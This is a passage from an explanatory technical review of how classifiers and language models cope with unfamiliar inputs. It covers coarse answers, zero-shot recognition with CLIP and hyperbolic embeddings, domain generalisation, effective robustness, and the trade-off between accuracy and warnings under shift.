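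Designers can avoid collecting new data by assuming a limit on how much the data will shift. If no event's probability changes by more than 0.05, coverage can't fall by more than five percentage points, so a target of 95% guarantees at least 90% coverage. This protects only against small shifts. In the satellite example, the share of hazy images rises by 40 percentage points, so no target below 100% could guarantee 90% coverage this way.

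### Vaguer statements from language models

A language model can also give a less specific answer that is more likely to be correct. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) notes that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to when Barack Obama was born, but ordinary tests compare an answer with only one level of detail. Yona and colleagues sample several answers from a model and combine them into one response based on what they have in common. If the samples give three different dates in 1961, the response might be just "1961".

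When the scoring accepted coarser answers, this method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average over standard ways of generating answers. The gain was larger for rarely mentioned people and things, which is encouraging for unfamiliar questions. But if a model gives the same wrong date in every sample, the samples won't show that a coarser answer is needed.

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) shorten long responses by splitting them into separate claims, scoring each claim and deleting those below a threshold. They set the threshold using example responses whose claims people have checked. For each example, they find the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is right, then apply the conformal formula to these thresholds. They report guarantees of 80% to 90% that everything left in a response is correct, while keeping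 most of the original text.

For the minor politician in the earlier example, this filtering could delete only her doubtful date of birth. The guarantee still depends on exchangeability. If engineers set the threshold using biographies of famous people, it may be too low for obscure people. In *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès point out that the reliability of such filtering can vary by topic even when the overall guarantee holds.

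### When a coarse answer is useless

A coarse answer is useful if every possibility it covers calls for the same action. Goren and colleagues imagine a brain scan for which a model gives three types of malignant tumour a probability of 0.33 each. No single type is probable enough to report, but "malignant" has a probability of 0.99, and doctors can act on that. Similarly, Wallin and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could treat an unfamiliar unicycle as a slow-moving vehicle.

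A coarser answer is useless if the decision depends on the missing detail. For example, "mushroom" doesn't help someone deciding whether to eat one. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) describes a system that stopped at a broader category than the true label for 7% of images at the most detailed level. An ecologist counting beetles might still be able to use those images, but one looking for a single rare species could not.

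Designers can allow for this when they set the threshold. Suppose a right coarse answer earns $w$ points and the usual four-point penalty applies to a wrong one. If the coarse answer has probability $p$, giving it is better than declining when

$$p > \frac{4}{4+w}$$

If "bird" is worth as much as the exact species, $w$ is 1 and the threshold stays at 0.8. If it is worth half as much, the threshold rises to 0.89, and the system should decline to classify the original photograph even though "bird" has a probability of 0.85. Using one threshold at every level of the tree therefore means valuing vague answers as highly as exact ones.

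Designers could also group classes by their consequences. A rescue team looking for somewhere to land a helicopter needs to distinguish pasture from forest, so "open ground" might be a good category but "vegetation" would be a poor one. But classifiers tend to confuse things that look alike. If an edible mushroom resembles a poisonous one, grouping them by appearance gives a reliable answer that doesn't tell anyone whether the mushroom is safe to eat. Grouping by safety puts the two mushrooms in different categories, so their probabilities can't be added together to give a more confident answer.

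## Answering correctly on unseen classes and domains

A coarser answer avoids mistakes by giving up detail, but some passive methods try to keep the detail. Zero-shot classification adds labels for classes that had no training images, so a satellite classifier could label a lake correctly even if it had never trained on one. Other methods prepare a model for new domains, so it still recognises a forest through haze or in images from a new sensor.

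### Describing a class instead of showing it

Early zero-shot systems relied on attributes, which are properties that several classes share. Suppose engineers train one detector for water and another for long, narrow shapes, using images of rivers, highways and forests. They also write down which attributes each class has, including lakes, which have water but aren't narrow. For a new image, the detectors give "water" a probability of 0.9 and "narrow" 0.2. If the attributes are independent, the classes get these probabilities:

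| Class | Water | Narrow | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| River | Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Forest | No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Highway | No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The system answers "lake" without having seen one. (The full method also allows for how common each attribute is among the training classes.)

An attribute can look different in a new class. *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017) gives the example of pigs and zebras, whose tails look very different. A tail detector trained on zebras might therefore miss a pig's tail.

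Later methods replaced the separate detectors with one compatibility score:

$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^\top W \phi(y)$$

Here $\theta(x)$ is the image's embedding, $\phi(y)$ is a list of numbers describing class $y$, and training adjusts the matrix $W$ so that the right class scores highest. To add a lake class, engineers supply a description $\phi(\text{lake})$ and leave $W$ unchanged. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) compared 13 methods. On AWA2, a set of animal photographs, separate attribute detectors identified 46.1% of unseen animals correctly, and a compatibility method called ALE identified 62.5%.

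### Comparing an image with written names

CLIP, which connects images with text, needs no hand-made list of attributes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. It has one encoder for images and another for text. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, and the loss was lower when each image's embedding was close to that of its own text and far from those of the other texts.

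Classifying a satellite image then takes four steps.

1. Engineers write a phrase for each class, such as "a satellite photo of a lake", and store the text encoder's embedding of it.
2. The image encoder converts the new image into an embedding $u$.
3. The system calculates the cosine similarity between $u$ and each text embedding $v$, which is $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
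4. It multiplies the similarities by a constant, fitted in training and capped at 100, and applies softmax.

Suppose the similarities are 0.30 for lake, 0.27 for river and 0.22 for forest. Multiplying them by a constant of 100 gives logits of 30, 27 and 22, and probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and less than 0.001. A small difference in similarity can therefore produce high confidence. If "lake" had not been one of the listed classes, "river" would have received 0.99.

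Softmax still divides the full probability among the listed names, which is why Dymond says zero-shot classification works only on known unknowns. Someone has to think of including lakes in the list before release. Adding the name afterwards takes much less work than retraining, but it changes the system that was tested.

The wording of the class names also affects CLIP's accuracy, since "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine. On ImageNet, putting each name after "a photo of a" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrases added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching an older network trained on the dataset's 1.28 million labelled photographs. But CLIP did poorly on EuroSAT's satellite images, so it would not have been a good choice for the satellite system.

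### When seen and unseen classes compete

ALE scored 62.5% on the conventional test. In the generalised test, where the model chooses among both seen and unseen classes, its accuracy on unseen animals fell to 14.0%. Training had raised the scores of the seen classes, so the model assigned most of the images to them.

Researchers usually combine the accuracy on seen classes, $s$, with that on unseen classes, $u$, in a harmonic mean:

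$$H = \frac{2su}{s+u}$$

A model with 80% accuracy on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 32%. If a model never predicts an unseen class, its harmonic mean is zero.

*Prototype-Guided Curriculum Learning for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) observes that many methods are still much more accurate on seen classes than on unseen ones. *CAST* (Heyden, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that narrows the gap. The next table shows results on AWA2, but the systems use different networks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

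| System | Seen | Unseen | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, as Xian and colleagues tested it | 81.8% | 14.0% | 23.9% |
| CLIP baseline in *CAST* | 41.9% | 61.3% | 49.8% |
| CAST | 89.6% | 46.2% | 60.9% |

CAST adds new classes to a trained classifier, whose last layer has a list of weights for each class. It finds the linear map that best converts CLIP's embeddings of the old class names into those weights, then applies the map to the embeddings of the new names to get weights for the new classes. This takes one calculation and no images. To reduce the bias towards old classes, CAST runs separate softmaxes over the old and new classes and takes the answer from whichever is more confident.

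A linear map learns nothing about directions that are absent from the embeddings of familiar class names. Heyden and colleagues measure how much of a new name's embedding lies in those directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dolphins and giraffes had values near zero, and CAST produced weights for them close to those that real photographs would have given. Blue whales had the highest value and the worst weights. Average accuracy also fell as this measure rose across four datasets. Engineers can calculate the measure before release, so they could use it to identify which new labels to distrust, but only for classes they have thought of.

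#### Problems with the harmonic mean

The harmonic mean weights seen and unseen classes equally, however often they occur. The CLIP baseline's harmonic mean is twice ALE's. But if only one animal in 100 belongs to an unseen class, ALE labels about 81% of all animals correctly and the CLIP baseline about 42%. A better summary for an operator would weight the accuracies by how common each group is and by the penalty for each kind of mistake.

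*Predicting Visual Exemplars of Unseen Classes for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) measures performance by the area under a curve of seen-class against unseen-class accuracy, and describes this as more complete than the harmonic mean. Engineers can trace the curve by subtracting increasing amounts from the scores of seen classes, which shifts answers towards unseen ones. The curve shows the available trade-offs between the two accuracies, while the harmonic mean describes a single point on it.

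The harmonic mean can also leave out the competition between familiar and new classes, because some work on CLIP measures accuracy on familiar classes with only those as candidates, and on new classes with only new ones. *DeCoOp* (2024) points out that this never tests whether the model can tell familiar from new. *OpenworldAUC* (2025) treats telling them apart as a separate stage, in which a detector sends each image to a classifier for familiar classes or one for new classes. Errors compound across the two stages, so if the detector is right 85% of the time and the classifiers 80% of the time, independently, the system is right on 68% of images.

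### Hyperbolic embeddings

A system that can't identify the exact class may still give a close answer. In *Hyperbolic Visual Embedding Learning for Zero-Shot Recognition*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to make a system's wrong answers fall on the parent class, so that it would label an unrecognised red squirrel a "tree squirrel" rather than a kangaroo.

They placed images and class names in a Poincaré ball. This is a model of hyperbolic space in which every point lies within a distance of 1 from the centre, but true distances grow without limit towards the edge:

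$$d(x, y) = \operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right)$$

Suppose the label "bird" is at the centre, "gull" is at (0.9, 0) and "pigeon" is at (0, 0.9), and an image lands halfway between the two species, at (0.45, 0.45). In ordinary geometry, the image is 0.64 from all three labels. In hyperbolic geometry, it is 1.50 from "bird" and 2.79 from each species, so the nearest label is the parent, "bird".

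Liu and colleagues trained a system on 1,000 ImageNet classes. On 1,589 unseen classes close to the training classes in ImageNet's class hierarchy, the system's first guess was the exact class or its immediate parent for 16.6% of images, compared with 9.2% for the best competing system in that test. Over all 20,841 unseen classes, the figures were 5.1% and 2.2%.

Even on the easier set, five in six of the model's first guesses were neither the correct class nor its parent. Dymond writes that the model named the correct parent in many cases, which is true only relative to the methods it was compared with. The test also left out DGP, which uses the tree of classes directly and named the exact class about twice as often on the easier set (26.2% against 13.3%).

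*H²em* (2025) applies hyperbolic embeddings to new combinations of familiar concepts. According to *Hyperbolic Geometry in Computer Vision* (2023), ambiguous images tend to land near the centre of the hyperbolic ball and clear ones near the edge, so an image's position could also serve as a confidence signal.

### Preparing for a new domain

A new name does nothing for the hazy forest, which the model has to recognise despite the haze.

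Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of the images with the same labels. For example, a model could identify forest by colour or by texture. Recoloured copies make the colour rule fail during training, so the model is more likely to learn the texture rule. Engineers have to guess which alterations will matter, and Koh and colleagues warned that gains on artificial shifts may not carry over to natural ones.

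Pretraining on broad data exposes the model to many conditions before it learns the task. Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit, and weight averaging is a way to limit the loss. If $\theta_0$ holds the parameters before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ those after it, engineers use

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They can also average several models fine-tuned from the same starting point. An ensemble has to run every member on each image, whereas averaging produces one network that costs no more to run than any other. The shared starting point matters because it keeps the networks' internal units in correspondence. In networks trained separately from scratch, the same unit might respond to water in one and to straight edges in another, and their average would usually be useless. Wortsman and colleagues, who proposed averaging CLIP's weights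 from before and after fine-tuning in 2021, reported better accuracy on shifted photographs with little or no loss on ImageNet.

#### Specialised training against careful ordinary training

Domain generalisation trains a model on data from several domains, such as four hospitals, so that it works in an unseen one, such as a fifth hospital. Many methods add a penalty for features that differ between the training domains. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested nine algorithms on seven collections of datasets under the same conditions. They found that ordinary training, which only minimises average error over all the training domains, matched or beat the specialised methods when carefully implemented.

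They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. The engineers have no labelled images from the fifth hospital, so they can't use those to choose the settings. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, recommend leaving out each known domain in turn, training on the rest, and keeping the settings that do best on the omitted domains. They argue that this is enough when combined with ordinary training and some limit on the model's complexity.

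Specialised methods' poor results may arise because their penalties make the model worse at the task itself, as *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes. A model may treat all the hospitals alike and still recognise tumours badly in each.

Ordinary training was a hard baseline to beat, even where it performed poorly. In Coloured MNIST, a test with two classes of handwritten digits, a digit's colour predicts its class in training, but one of the three test sets reverses that relation. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ordinary training scored 21.1% on the reversed set, where guessing would score 50%. Averaged over all three test sets, ordinary training scored 52.7%, and 13 earlier specialised methods did only slightly better, at 53.0% to 54.9%. The paper's own method averaged 65.4%, mostly because it did better on the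 reversed set.

More recent evidence suggests that the 2020 result does not always hold. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. One model was trained on altered images with an extra objective designed to make it ignore changes in a scene's appearance. It completed 69.1% of tasks on average under four kinds of visual change. The same base model, trained in the ordinary way on the same altered images, did worse under all four. The method's developers ran this comparison themselves, and one existing model did better than theirs when only the background or lighting changed.

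### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models' accuracy on shifted data often correlated closely with their accuracy on the original distribution. The correlation held across many model designs, training-set sizes and training times, and for several kinds of data, including FMoW's satellite images. It was weaker for Camelyon17's tissue images from a new hospital and for some artificial corruptions.

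Across models, the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data is usually close to a straight line when each accuracy $a$ is plotted as log-odds, $\ln(a/(1-a))$. Suppose haze lowers the log-odds of every ordinary model by 1. A model with 80% accuracy on clear images then gets about 60% on hazy ones, and a model with 90% gets about 77%, so the better model stays ahead even though both lose a lot of accuracy.

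Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on shifted data and what the line predicts. If $\beta$ is the function the line describes,

$$\text{effective robustness} = a_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(a_{\text{original}})$$

A model that gets 80% on clear images and 70% on hazy ones has an effective robustness of about ten percentage points. A model that gets 90% and 77% has none, but it is still the better choice for hazy images because it is more accurate on them. Effective robustness measures whether a method changes the relation between accuracy on clear and hazy images, not which model is most accurate.

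CLIP was much more accurate under shift than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. Radford and colleagues compared it with ImageNet models on seven natural shifts, including sketches and video frames. Zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. When they fitted a linear classifier to its features on ImageNet, accuracy there rose by 9.2 percentage points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly and most of the effective robustness disappeared. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise finds that fine-tuning lowers robustness, though a significant amount remains.

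*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) says that most benchmarks for vision-language models still use the sort of everyday photographs the models were trained on, and that strong models may do much worse on medical images, charts or photographs taken in unusual lighting. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) says that nobody has yet rigorously evaluated these models, including the more recent SigLIP2, on naturally occurring images that are hard to classify. A high score on familiar photographs therefore can't show how far the line still applies.

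### Does breadth only enlarge the training distribution?

CLIP may not have learned to handle unfamiliar inputs. It trained on so many images that sketches and video frames may already have been familiar. Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean classifying a dataset the model didn't train on, even if it has seen many captioned pictures of the same classes.

Overlap between training and test data has inflated zero-shot results before. Researchers used to extract image features with a network trained on ImageNet, which contained most of the supposedly unseen animals in AWA2's standard test. The SAE method scored 80.7% on that test, but 54.1% when Xian and colleagues chose test animals that were not in the ImageNet classes.

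Copied test images don't explain CLIP's accuracy on unseen classes and domains. Radford and colleagues searched 35 datasets for near-duplicates of CLIP's training images and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed a dataset's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, though they couldn't check how many duplicates their detector had missed. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images were, then trained new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy.

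The pruning experiment removed the sketches most similar to the test sketches but left other sketches in. It is evidence against reliance on close matches, but it doesn't show that a model could recognise a style it had never seen. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) concludes that data overlap might explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, and finds that CLIP isn't robust to artificial shifts.

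CLIP's robustness seems to come from the breadth of its training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) trained CLIP-style models on a set of ImageNet photographs with their original captions. At the same ImageNet accuracy, these models did roughly as well on shifted data as ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, so learning from language did not produce the robustness by itself.

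The sceptic is therefore probably right about much of the mechanism. That suits an operator, who wants a model that has already been trained on hazy images, but it limits what anyone can infer about the next shift. Success on sketches is weak evidence about satellite images, where the original CLIP performed poorly. The encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested became badly overconfident under cloud even when they had been trained on satellite images.

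### Does a more robust model give less warning?

A model that stays accurate further from its training data could be more dangerous when it fails. Operators would have seen few mistakes and might have stopped checking its answers. Its confidence might also stay high, because many unusual inputs were easy.

Dymond notes that zero-shot methods often lack reliable confidence estimates, and there is some evidence that improving accuracy can make these estimates less reliable. *DeCoOp* examined prompt tuning, which replaces CLIP's hand-written phrase with numbers fitted to labelled images of familiar classes. On one dataset, tuning made the model better at telling familiar classes apart but worse at telling new classes apart. Its confidence also became a less reliable sign that an image belonged to a new class.

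Methods for detecting a model's mistakes can still work under moderate shifts in the data. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method that detects mistakes by comparing an image with the spread of each class's training features. It outperformed competing methods on newly collected photographs and artificially corrupted images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen for their difficulty, the shift was large enough to expose the limits of methods that rely on training data. Broad pretraining was associated with better calibration in tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, so it does not always make a model's confidence less trustworthy.

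A weaker warning may be acceptable if the model is wrong less often. The next table compares two imaginary models, one narrow and one broad. The broad model makes fewer mistakes, but its warning misses a larger share of them.

| Haze | Model | Mistakes in 100 images | Share the warning misses | Unnoticed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Narrow | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Light | Broad | 15 | 60% | 9 |
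| Heavy | Narrow | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| Heavy | Broad | 40 | 60% | 24 |

In light haze, the broad model is slightly safer even though its warning is much worse. In heavy haze, it still gives more right answers, but it also gives users more unflagged mistakes. Which model is better overall depends on how often heavy haze occurs and how much harm an unflagged mistake does.

None of these studies directly tests the claim that robustness delays failure and makes it harder to notice. *DeCoOp* compares two versions of one model on new classes but does not gradually increase the shift. A direct test would take models with the same accuracy on clear images but different effective robustness, increase the haze until each one failed, and record how many of its mistakes the warning caught at each level of haze. An operator can run this test before release, provided the simulated haze is heavy enough to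 make even the most robust model fail.
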